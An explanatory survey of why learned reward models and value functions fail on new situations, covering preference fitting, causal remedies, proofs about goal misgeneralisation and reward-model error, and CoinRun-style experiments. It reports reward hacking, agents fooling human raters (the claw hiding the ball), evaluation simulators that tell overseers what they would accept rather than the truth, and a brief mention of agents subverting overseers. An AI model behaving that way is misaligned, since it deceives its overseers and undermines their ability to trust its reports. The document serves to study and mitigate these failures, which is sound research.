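# Why learned value functions may fail on new situations, and remedies based on causal structure

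## What a learned value function is, and what it means for one to fail on new situations

A learned value function is an AI system's representation of how good an outcome is, acquired from data rather than written by a programmer. Developers use these functions because most of what people want from a machine is hard to express as a formula. Nobody can write an equation for a helpful answer, but people can say which of two answers they prefer, and a learning algorithm can fit a score to many thousands of these judgements. However, very different scoring functions can fit the same judgements and may disagree almost anywhere outside the training examples. A system can therefore pass every test that resembles its training and still value the wrong thing when circumstances change. Researchers call such a change a distribution shift and describe the new situations as "out of distribution".

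### The strict sense and the wider one

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and collecting numerical rewards, "value function" has a narrow meaning. Take a policy π, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. The value of a state s is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π from then on, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes as

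V_π(s) = E_π[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s].

The E stands for an average over all possible random outcomes, and a discount factor γ below 1 makes distant rewards count for less. A value function of this kind takes the rewards as given and forecasts how much reward is still to come.

Below, "value function" also covers reward models and the goals that an agent's behaviour reveals. Developers fit a reward model to human or synthetic judgements of behaviour, then use it to train another system. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes a reward model, which estimates the quality of a whole answer, from a value function in the narrow sense, which estimates the reward that remains from some point within the answer.

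Goals inferred from behaviour are learned value functions in the loosest sense. Many agents have no separate part that scores outcomes, yet the best short description of their behaviour is that they pursue a goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, count an agent's behaviour as consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well without further tuning. They require neither an internal representation of the goal nor a "desire" to pursue it. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, define internally represented goals more strictly, requiring the policy to select its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes.

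Using one name for all of these is convenient, but they can conflict within a single agent. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game whose levels end at a wall. The agent's value estimate peaked just before the wall, but when the experimenters made the wall permeable, its policy took it straight through.

### Where the error gets in

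Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chat assistants, has two stages. First, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. Then a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's policy so that its answers score highly. Learning can go wrong at either stage.

A reward model can misrepresent what people want, sometimes because their judgements are mistaken. Ngo and colleagues describe a policy that was supposed to learn to grab a ball with a claw. It instead learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people who gave the feedback. In other cases the judgements are correct, but the reward model links them to the wrong property of what people saw.

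At the policy stage, an agent can learn the wrong goal even if its reward is correct throughout training. It may learn a proxy goal, which leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the proxy. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When its partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed just as skilfully.

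An agent can also fail because it lacks capability. When the experimenters turned the same agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This kind of failure is often less harmful than pursuing the wrong goal. In this environment, an agent that stands still or moves at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, whereas the agent that followed the bad leader accumulated heavy penalties. To separate the two kinds of failure, Shah and colleagues count a case as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent is capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would bring the ability out. They call this definition of capability provisional, and people could disagree about how much tuning counts as a little.

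A misspecified reward is a different fault. The reward departs from what the designer wants, and the agent earns a high score by exploiting the gap, which researchers call reward hacking. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralisation by measuring the training reward in the new situation. An agent that exploits a bad reward still scores well on it, while one that has misgeneralised scores poorly because it is pursuing something else.

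The difference between incompetence and a wrong goal matters for repairs, because making an agent more competent can also make it better at pursuing a wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts how the world will change and one that predicts reward. A better model of the world makes this agent more competent, but if the reward part is biased, the improvement also lets it steer more efficiently towards the wrong outcome.

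Whether a failure counts as wrong generalisation or a misspecified reward can depend on which part of training one considers. Suppose people judge answers correctly and the reward model learns to score their length. The reward model has generalised wrongly from correct feedback, but the policy is trained on a reward that was misspecified from the start. Some methods don't have these two stages. Direct preference optimisation, for example, trains the policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model, so a misreading of people's choices directly affects what the policy favours. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) spells out the reward implicit in the resulting policy, which grows with the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under a fixed reference policy.

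### From choices to scores

The usual bridge between the choices people make and a numerical reward is the Bradley–Terry model. Give every answer a reward r. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is then the logistic function σ of the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. To fit a reward model, developers minimise the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the comparisons in their data, which makes the observed choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strongly people prefer one answer to another, adds that the data support meaningful comparisons only between items or features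 that similar training comparisons connect.

A small example shows how much room that leaves. Let the reward of an answer depend on two properties,

r = a × correctness + b × length,

where correctness is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and length is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. Every training pair sets a correct long answer against a wrong short one. People care only about correctness, but they slip now and then, and choose the correct long answer 88 per cent of the time. The difference in reward within each pair is a + b, so the model fits the data as well as it possibly can whenever a + b = 2. Nothing in the data determines how to divide the 2 between the weights.

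Training never included a pair with a correct short answer and a wrong long one. The difference in reward for such a pair is a − b, so it now matters how the reward is divided between correctness (a) and length (b).

| Weights (a, b) | Probability of preferring correct long to wrong short (training) | Probability of preferring correct short to wrong long (new) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
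| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Correctness is a causal feature, meaning that it makes an answer better by the intended standard. Length is a spurious feature because it is correlated with good answers in the training data but doesn't make them good. A model with weights (0, 2) has learned to reward only length, and a million more training pairs of the same kind would give no reason to correct it. A held-out test set of the same kind wouldn't either, because all three models make identical predictions on it.

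The weights that training finds depend on things unrelated to what people want. If both weights start at zero and the algorithm follows the slope of the loss downhill, they grow at the same rate and end at (1, 1), where the model scores a correct short answer and a wrong long one equally. If length is instead recorded on a scale where a long answer counts as 3 rather than 1, the weight on length grows three times as fast as the weight on correctness. Training then stops at a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, and the model gives the correct short answer a probability of only 0.17. Shah and colleagues similarly say that when two settings of a neural network both do well in training, the network's inductive biases (built-in leanings towards some solutions over others) and random effects such as its starting weights determine which one emerges.

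Moya and colleagues study the same structure with many features instead of two. They split the features into core ones, which people's preference depends on, and spurious ones, which it does not depend on. They observe that training can lower the logistic loss by using either group, as long as that group predicts the winner.

The example is extreme because correctness and length always go together in training. Real data contain short correct answers, and enough of them would determine the weights if the reward really were a weighted sum of this form. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer answers are systematically over-represented among those annotators choose. It also describes prompts on which annotators favour the longer answer and penalising length does harm, so whether length is spurious depends partly on the question.

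Overvaluing length is also fairly harmless. The essay *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* proposes a more worrying example, which is overvaluing apparent success. For most of training, an assistant looks most successful by being helpful, honest and harmless. An agent with enough freedom and ability gains other options, such as subverting its overseers, that may look just as successful without being helpful, honest or harmless.

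### Seeing an answer's length and changing it

We can't tell from the comparisons in the example why correctness and length go together. A causal graph shows a guess about the reason, with each variable as a node and each direct influence as an arrow. Suppose careful writers produce correct, long answers and hurried writers produce wrong, short ones. The graph then has arrows from care to correctness, from care to length, and from correctness to the choice people make, but no arrow from length to the choice. Care is a confounder, an outside factor that influences both what people judge and how they judge it. Here it affects the answer's length directly and people's choice through correctness, which creates a misleading association between length and approval. The judge's tastes can also be a confounder. On a chat service, the same user often writes the question and rates the answers, so the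 user's tastes affect both which answers are compared and which of them wins.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses Judea Pearl's structural causal model, the standard formal version of such a graph. Each variable has a function that computes its value from its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and a random term that stands for everything the model leaves out. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves all the other functions unchanged.

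In the example, only hurried writers give short answers, so seeing that an answer is short is conclusive evidence that it is wrong. But shortening a correct answer, which is an intervention on length, leaves it correct. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, describes this as the difference between seeing and doing, and stresses that observations cannot in general settle questions about doing without added assumptions about the causal structure, however large the dataset. The next level after doing is imagining, which concerns what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different.

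A counterfactual example applies that last idea to the training data. It is a copy of an example with one chosen property changed and the rest kept the same. If people find a correct long answer and its shortened copy equally good, the Bradley–Terry model must satisfy σ(b) = 0.5, so b = 0 and therefore a = 2. A modest number of such pairs can determine a and b, which no number of the original pairs could do. Making the copies is difficult because it is hard to shorten a text without changing anything else, and Moya and colleagues assume only that their edits approximately preserve the core features.

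Distribution shifts fit the same scheme. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which also formally defines goal misgeneralisation, represents a shift as an intervention that gives some variables new probability distributions. In one of its examples, a weather-reporting AI begins to receive reports from hotter countries, so the average temperature rises from 10°C to 20°C. For a chat assistant, users might start to ask for brief replies. That changes the mechanism behind length, and a reward model with weights (2, 0) keeps working while one with weights (0, 2) fails. If what people want changes, the mechanism behind the verdict itself has changed, and even a model that had found exactly the right causal features is out of date.

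### Adding decisions and utilities

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and for the utility it receives. Circles usually represent chance variables, squares represent decisions, and diamonds represent utilities. An arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides.

Everitt and colleagues draw a causal diagram for a system that recommends posts. The choice of posts influences the user's opinions, and posts and opinions together influence clicks, which are the utility. The diagram shows that the system can raise clicks by changing the user's opinions, which the designers would rather prevent. In a weather example from Friedl and colleagues, the agent sees measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and has to answer a question about sunshine, which nobody measured. Sunshine influences the measurements, so the agent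 can make a good guess. But no arrow runs from sunshine to the utility, because developers cannot directly reward the agent for matching something they do not observe.

The assistant from the worked example fits into such a diagram. Its decision is which answer to give, and that decision determines both correctness and length. The developers want an arrow from correctness to utility. If the reward model has weights (0, 2), the only arrow into utility comes from length. The reward is then misspecified, and an assistant that maximises it does exactly what its training rewards. In goal misgeneralisation, the training diagram has the intended arrow, but the assistant behaves as though the arrow came from length. As long as the only answers available are correct long ones and wrong short ones, the same decision is best under both diagrams, so an observer couldn't tell which one describes the assistant,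 however many choices they watched.

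## Proofs that good training results do not fix what a system values

The example of correctness and length is a toy case, which leaves open whether richer training would remove the problem. Proofs can partly answer this question because they cover every system that meets their assumptions, including systems nobody has built. But they can't show how often real training meets those assumptions, or how often a possible failure occurs.

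### Goals with the same best behaviour in training

Friedl and colleagues begin with a causal influence diagram of the environment in which an agent learns. The developers choose a utility U as the training objective and can train the agent on a set of distributions, S. In this framework, an agent is a rule that gives a policy for every distribution, inside or outside S.

Their central definition is goal-environment ambiguity. Training is ambiguous between U and another utility Ũ if the two have exactly the same optimal policies on every distribution in S. In the toy case, U could count correct answers and Ũ could count long ones. Ambiguity depends on which situations S contains, not on how many examples the developers draw from them.

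Ambiguity is harmless if the two utilities also agree everywhere else. Friedl and colleagues therefore add a second notion, substantial divergence. Ũ diverges substantially from U if, on some distribution, every policy that maximises Ũ does far worse on U than the best policy. (They set no threshold for "far worse".) Prompts that offer a correct short answer and a wrong long one are such a distribution.

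Goal misgeneralisation then has a formal definition with two conditions:

1. On every training distribution, the agent's policy is optimal for U.
2. On the new distributions, its policy is optimal for some other utility Ũ and very suboptimal for U.

These conditions are stricter than Shah and colleagues' test of capability, which allows a little tuning. They require the agent to be exactly optimal. Hardly any real system meets this requirement outside very small environments, so the definition describes an ideal that real agents approach to varying degrees.

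The main result, Lemma 1, concerns a training method that may output any agent that is optimal for U on S. If training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, this method may output an agent that misgeneralises its goal. The proof takes four steps:

1. Consider an agent that is optimal for Ũ on every distribution, in training and elsewhere.
2. Because of the ambiguity, each of its policies on S is also optimal for U.
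3. It is therefore one of the agents that the method may output.
4. Because Ũ diverges from U, there is a distribution on which this agent does far worse on U than it could. That distribution must lie outside S, since on S the agent is optimal for U.

The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the premise about the training method. If a method may output any agent with perfect training results, and one of those agents has the wrong goal, then the method may output that agent. The lemma is still useful because it shows two things that developers could change. They could add training situations in which the goals recommend different behaviour, which is the idea behind *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Or they could find a training method that favours the agent with the right goal over others with equally good training results.

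Friedl and colleagues call a method with no such leaning "indifferent" between two agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it may output either. Lemma 1 therefore concerns what developers can guarantee and does not give the probability that training will go wrong. A method that continues training until the agent reaches some level of performance is not indifferent between an agent above that level and one below it. But this requirement cannot distinguish between two agents that perform equally well in training, because both meet it.

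### Predicting the evaluator instead of the truth

Friedl and colleagues developed the lemma for the problem of training an AI to report what it knows about things its developers cannot check. In one of their examples, an agent learns to judge whether code is correct from examples labeled by a human engineer, and every label is right. Later the agent is given code with subtle faults that the engineer would miss. It could have learned to report either whether the code works or what the engineer would say about it. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that reports what the engineer would say an evaluation simulator.

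This is another case of goal-environment ambiguity. One utility equals 1 when the agent gives the answer most likely to be true given what it can observe, and the other equals 1 when the agent's answer matches the evaluator's verdict. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the same policies are optimal for both. The utilities diverge in any other situation where the evaluator would make mistakes. Lemma 1 then applies, and a training method that doesn't distinguish between equally capable agents may produce the simulator, even though all the feedback was correct.

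In this case the simulator follows a straightforward reading of the feedback. The developers can only reward agreement with the evaluator, so that agreement is the training objective. The honest agent has to depart from that objective in new situations.

The problem is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. Suppose the engineer always passes code with one particular kind of fault. On such code, the agent's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth, and only the guess about the verdict earns the reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that every agent with optimal performance must then be an evaluation simulator, whereas without such mistakes it only may be one. Making the agent more capable therefore makes the bad outcome more certain. Random mistakes don't have this effect, because an agent that can't predict them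 still does best by giving its best guess about the truth.

This stronger theorem has narrower conditions. It covers agents that make a single decision that affects only their own reward, and it relies on an earlier theorem that a sufficiently robust agent must have learned a correct causal model of its environment. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the agent use the same variables to describe the world, although a very capable AI might use quite different ones.

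Their result is weaker than the paper's title, which refers to impossibility, might suggest. It shows that no method relying only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent. It does not rule out methods that usually succeed, or methods that use something besides behaviour. One direction they suggest for future work is feedback based on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network.

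### One record of behaviour, two internal models

Lemma 1 is about agents whose goals differ. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an agent's behaviour in new situations can be just as unpredictable when its goal is known. Observers still don't know how the agent's internal model links actions to outcomes, and hence how much value the agent assigns to each action.

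The proofs represent the AI's internal model as a structural causal model. This is not a claim about how the AI really computes its decisions. The proofs also rely on three strong assumptions that favor the observer: the AI chooses the decision its model predicts will give the highest expected utility, the observer knows the results of every possible decision in the training environment, and the AI is "grounded", meaning that its model predicts those results exactly.

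Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease. Blood pressure, Z, also influences recovery. Patients fall into five equally common types, which differ in unobserved ways. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models for the AI, here called A and B, that agree about everything that happens in training. The aim is to predict what the AI will do for patients who also take a second drug that fixes Z at 1. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the outcome under treatment 0 and then under treatment 1, with 1 for recovery and 0 for no recovery.

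| Patient type | Z in training | Outcomes in training (both models) | Outcomes with Z fixed at 1, model A | Outcomes with Z fixed at 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Share who recover | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

In training, treatment 1 works better, and both models predict the results perfectly. Once the second drug fixes Z, an AI with model A still chooses treatment 1, because it predicts that 80 per cent of patients will recover with treatment 1 and 20 per cent with treatment 0. An AI with model B chooses treatment 0, because it predicts that 80 per cent will recover with treatment 0 and 40 per cent with treatment 1. Watching the AI in the training environment, for however long, would not show which model it has.

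The table also shows why the models disagree. Patients of types 1 and 4 already had Z = 1 in training, so the second drug changes nothing for them and the models must agree. Patients of types 2, 3 and 5 had Z = 0. Nobody has observed how they respond to treatment with Z = 1, so a model can assume any response.

From this follows the condition for ruling out a decision. To be sure that the AI won't choose decision b, an observer needs some alternative a that looks better under every internal model that fits the data. The hardest case is a model in which a fails for everyone whose Z the intervention changes, while b succeeds for all of them. Write P_a for probabilities when the AI takes decision a, and let z be the value that the intervention imposes. When the AI sees no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out b if and only if, for some a,

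P_a(Y = 1, Z = z) > P_b(Y = 1, Z = z) + P_b(Z ≠ z),

where Y = 1 means recovery. Bellot and colleagues' theorem has a more general formula for an AI that also observes some context. The "only if" matters as much as the "if": whenever the inequality fails, they can construct internal models that fit all the behaviour and rank the decisions in opposite ways.

In the example, the observer can rule out neither treatment. Ruling out treatment 0 would require 0.4 to exceed 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, and ruling out treatment 1 would require 0.2 to exceed 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0.

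The AI could be predictable if the new situation had been more common in training. Suppose 90 per cent of training patients had Z = 1, and that among them treatment 1 cured 80 per cent and treatment 0 cured 40 per cent. The left side of the inequality is then 0.72 and the right side is 0.36 + 0.10 = 0.46, so the observer can be certain that the AI won't choose treatment 0. When the treatments don't affect Z, the inequality can hold only if more than half of the training cases already had the value that the intervention imposes. Only 40 per cent did in the original example, so no pattern of recoveries could have made the AI predictable.

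Bellot and colleagues then vary the assumptions. The bounds tighten if the AI has also learned the effects of its decisions in other environments, where experimenters fixed some of the relevant variables. If the AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, the observer cannot rule out any decision, whatever the data. They also prove that an observer can never tell from behaviour whether a decision is fair by the AI's own model, meaning that the expected utility would be the same if the person had belonged to a different group. Any record of behaviour is compatible with both perfect fairness and large departures from it.

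The most relevant variation for learned values drops the assumption that the AI pursues the intended goal. Suppose the medical AI has acquired its own measure of health, and the observer knows only that it indicates health in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the intended measure does. The shortfalls of 0.4 and 0.8 can then grow to 0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, both shortfalls can reach 1, the worst possible value, and the AI's behaviour in training gives no information about its choice. A developer who wants to predict what an AI will do from its behaviour in training therefore needs some independent reason to think that its goal is close to the intended one.

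### Accurate reward models with bad optimal policies

These results concern agents whose training performance is perfect. A reward model is never perfect, but developers can measure its error on held-out data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) examines when a small error means little harm. An "error-regret mismatch" occurs when a reward model has a low error on its data but the policy that maximises it has high regret. The main cause is a distribution shift that training creates. Optimising the policy moves it towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including behaviour that hardly appeared in the data.

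The paper's results depend on its definition of a safe data distribution, which Lukas Fluri gives in a summary. R is the true reward, and D is the distribution of the data used to train the reward model. D assigns a probability to every pair of a situation and an action, such as a prompt and an answer for a chat assistant. The error of a reward model is its average distance from R under D, divided by the difference between the highest and lowest true reward. Regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. Given a permitted error ε and a regret limit L, D is safe if, for every reward model with an error of at most ε, every policy that is optimal for that reward model has a regret below L.

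The word "every" makes this a worst-case definition. A single reward model that meets the error limit and leads to a bad policy makes D unsafe, even if no training run would produce it.

There is some good news. If D gives every state-action pair a positive probability, then for any regret limit there is an error small enough to make D safe. The reason is that an error close to zero forces the reward model to be nearly right everywhere, and at some point it has the same best policies as the true reward. The paper also gives a formula for how small is small enough. D is safe if

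ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × (smallest probability in D) × L.

J is the total discounted reward that a policy collects, and γ is the discount factor. The range of J is the difference in J between the best and worst policies.

To see what this demands, take a million state-action pairs, all equally likely, and a regret limit of 0.1. The factors that involve J, R and γ depend on the environment, but there is a limit to how much they can help. At each step the rewards of two policies can differ by at most the range of R, and the discount weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ). Hence (1 − γ) times the ratio of the ranges is never more than 1. With that most favourable value,

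ε < 0.707 × 0.000001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.00000007,

or about 7 in 100 million. A reward model that was exactly right about 999,999 pairs and completely wrong about one would have an average error of 1 in a million, which is 14 times too much. If all the error fell on a single pair, the model could misjudge that pair by only about 7 per cent of the reward's range.

The example is also favorable because all the pairs are equally likely. In real data, some pairs are much rarer than others, and the permitted error shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest pair. A chat assistant could give far more than a million answers to a single prompt, almost all of them with negligible probability. The bound is provably tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof wouldn't help much.

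The formula gives a sufficient condition, so a larger error need not lead to a bad policy, but a second result shows how easily it can. D is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and all the state-action pairs it visits have a combined probability below ε under D. The proof uses a reward model that is correct on all other pairs but scores the bad policy's pairs above them. Its average error stays below ε because the data so rarely include the bad policy's pairs, yet that policy is optimal under this reward model.

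Fluri illustrates this with a chatbot that should refuse requests such as how to build a bomb. The reward model learns from the training data to penalise harmful answers. But a harmful answer can be written in so many styles, such as in different languages or with a cat emoji in place of every space, that at least one will be very rare in the data. If the reward model gives harmful answers in that style a high score, its measured error barely changes, but a policy trained to maximise the model's reward may learn to use the style.

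With enough such styles, no choice of data is safe. Suppose the permitted error is 1 per cent and there are 100 bad policies, each with its own answer style, so that no two ever give the same answer. Whatever distribution the developers choose, the policies' shares of the data can't add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least one policy has a share of 1 per cent or less, which is within the permitted error.

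More data from the same distribution makes a measured error more reliable, but doesn't by itself close these gaps. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes a related argument about a reward model that cannot represent people's true reward exactly. With unlimited data, the model learns the best approximation for the original policy's answers, which may not be the best one for the trained policy's answers. Training may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited data and unlimited reinforcement learning.

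### Penalties for straying from a reference policy

Developers know about this danger and usually don't maximise the reward model's score alone. They subtract a penalty that grows as the new policy departs from a reference policy, typically the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty is usually a multiple λ of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy.

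Fluri and colleagues find the same pattern with penalties as without them. If the reference policy leaves room for improvement, a sufficiently accurate reward model guarantees a result better than the reference policy. But for any fixed error and penalty strength, data distributions that give too little probability to what the worst policy would do are still unsafe. Another theorem covers reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty, assuming people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If every prompt has at least one bad answer that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give, the data are unsafe whichever prompts the developers choose. They expect real language models to meet this condition because these models concentrate most of their probability on a tiny fraction of answers.

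A KL penalty can fail to stop a policy from exploiting an error in the learned reward. The best policy under the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/λ), where r is the learned reward. If the reference policy gives a bad answer with a probability of one in a billion, and the reward model scores it 25λ above all the others, the new policy gives it almost 99 per cent of the time, because e²⁵ is about 72 billion. The training comparisons would rarely have exposed the error, since that answer appears in about one pair in 500 million.

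How well a KL penalty protects against a reward model's errors depends on how those errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned reward as true utility plus an error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not exponentially rare, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high learned reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy and still be no more useful than it. The policy does this by producing answers with enormous errors slightly more often. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, then true utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

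Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, partly by scoring tens of thousands of random or generated texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which is mildly reassuring. But they think the independence assumption probably fails in practice, and warn that future reward models could have heavier tails.

Penalizing the chi-squared divergence between the trained and reference policies' occupancy measures gives a stronger guarantee. An occupancy measure records how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward under this penalty, assuming that the learned and true rewards have a positive correlation r across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*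 (2026), the required strength of the penalty is σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the learned reward under the reference policy. This is 0.44σ at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.87σ at 0.5.

The chi-squared divergence helps because it penalises making rare behaviour common far more heavily than KL divergence does. Raising an answer's probability from one in a billion to one half adds about 10 units of KL divergence but about 250 million units of chi-squared divergence. As a result, a policy under this penalty can hardly adopt any behaviour, good or bad, that the reference policy almost never shows. The guarantee is also relative to the reference policy, so the result may be far from the best possible. Developers also have to know the correlation with a true reward that they cannot observe directly.

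Another option is to stop optimising early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a stopping rule that provably avoids the point where further optimisation of an imperfect reward lowers the true reward.

### What the proofs leave out about learning

One objection to these proofs is that real learning algorithms don't pick at random among the solutions that fit the training data. Neural networks have inductive biases, which may make them unlikely to learn the bizarre reward models and goals that the proofs rely on. A network that has learned to penalise instructions for bombs in English, French and German will probably penalise them in Italian too, even if a worst-case analysis can't guarantee it.

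Fluri largely accepts this point. He notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and that nobody knows how far the failures he and his co-authors analyse explain the errors of real systems. The definition of safety ignores how likely training is to find the harmful reward model, because the analysis treats the learning procedure as a black box. He calls the results "weak evidence" that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. He also rightly argues that the theorem about human feedback answers part of the objection, since it includes the particular loss and penalty that developers use. But that theorem still covers every reward model that fits people's choices closely enough, so it leaves out how a network extends what it has learned to unfamiliar answers, which matters most here.

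Friedl and colleagues do not list inductive bias among the limits of their work, and it enters their argument only through the premise that training is indifferent. If a training method reliably favoured the intended goal, Lemma 1 would still be true but would not apply to that method. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not capture the practical limits of AI decision-making. They also show that partial knowledge of the causal structure makes an AI more predictable. In one variation of their medical example, measuring an additional variable that accounts for all the confounding between blood pressure and recovery makes the bounds strictly tighter.

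So the objection is sound as far as it goes. It would be reassuring, however, only if the bias favoured the intended goal, and there is theoretical work which suggests that it sometimes does the reverse. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, analyse an idealised learner that gradually shifts its weight between policies as it gathers experience. To a good approximation, it favours the policy with the lowest value of

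n × G + c × log n,

where n is the number of episodes the learner has seen, G is the policy's regret in training, and c measures the policy's complexity.

Under goal-environment ambiguity, the intended goal and the proxy have the same training regret, so the first term is equal for both and the learner prefers the simpler policy however long training continues. If the proxy does slightly worse in training, the learner eventually abandons it, but this can take a while. Elliott and colleagues trained networks to reach a piece of cheese in a grid, where the cheese was often in the top-left corner. Many of the networks first learned to head for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on the way, and only later learned to go straight to the cheese. The average estimated complexity was 126 for the corner policy and 329 for the cheese policy. If the corner policy's regret were higher by 0.1,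 a figure chosen for illustration, the idealised learner would switch after about 20,000 episodes. If training stopped before then, the agent would have learned the simpler goal.

*You Are What You Eat* (2025) applies the same reasoning to human values. Even if the training data make the intended behaviour the unique best solution, a shortcut that fits most of the data may be much simpler than all the exceptions and distinctions that people care about. A network given a finite amount of training could then learn the shortcut instead. If so, removing the ambiguity that Lemma 1 requires would be necessary for a guarantee but not sufficient. The bias towards simplicity also helps to explain why networks generalise at all, so it is not a defect in itself, but *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) identifies tasks on which it is suboptimal. The cases that paper examines include shortcut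 learning.

Elliott and colleagues prove their theorem only for the idealised learner, under conditions that hold when actions have predictable effects. They leave open how closely ordinary gradient-based training resembles that learner. Their grid experiment fits the theory's predictions, but it covers only one small environment. They also point out that a different starting assumption about which policies are likely can delay or prevent the switch from one policy to another, so developers might be able to change the bias.

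## Experiments with agents that competently pursue the wrong goal

The proofs do not show whether ordinary training produces an agent with a wrong goal when the right one fits equally well. Researchers can test this by building a small simulated world, rewarding an agent correctly for reaching the intended goal, and then changing something that never varied in training. Such worlds also take so little compute that researchers can train hundreds of agents and vary their training one detail at a time.

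### A coin that was always in the same place

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this kind of failure with deep reinforcement learning. Their best-known agent plays CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The agent saw only the screen's pixels and trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so that it couldn't just memorise a sequence of moves. But in every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

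When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In a talk on the work, they distinguish this from a failure of capability, which they produced by changing the contrast of the image so that the agent could no longer interpret it.

An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the experimenters also worked out how often it would collect an invisible coin. Their agent missed the visible coin less often than it would have missed an invisible one, which suggests that the coin still attracted it a little. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten random seeds (numbers that determine the random choices in a training run). Their agents earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

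Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in 2 per cent of levels, or about 2,000 in 100,000, made the agents miss the coin far less often, and larger shares helped more. Shah and colleagues got a similar result when they placed the coin at random within the last fifth of each training level. Their agents then found coins anywhere. The proofs about goal-environment ambiguity give reason to expect this improvement, since even a few levels with a moved coin give the two goals different optimal policies. They give no reason to expect that so few levels would be enough.

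The 2 per cent figure does not apply to every task. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the top right corner, and the agents went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a square region around the corner. These agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, although location had become an imperfect guide long before that.

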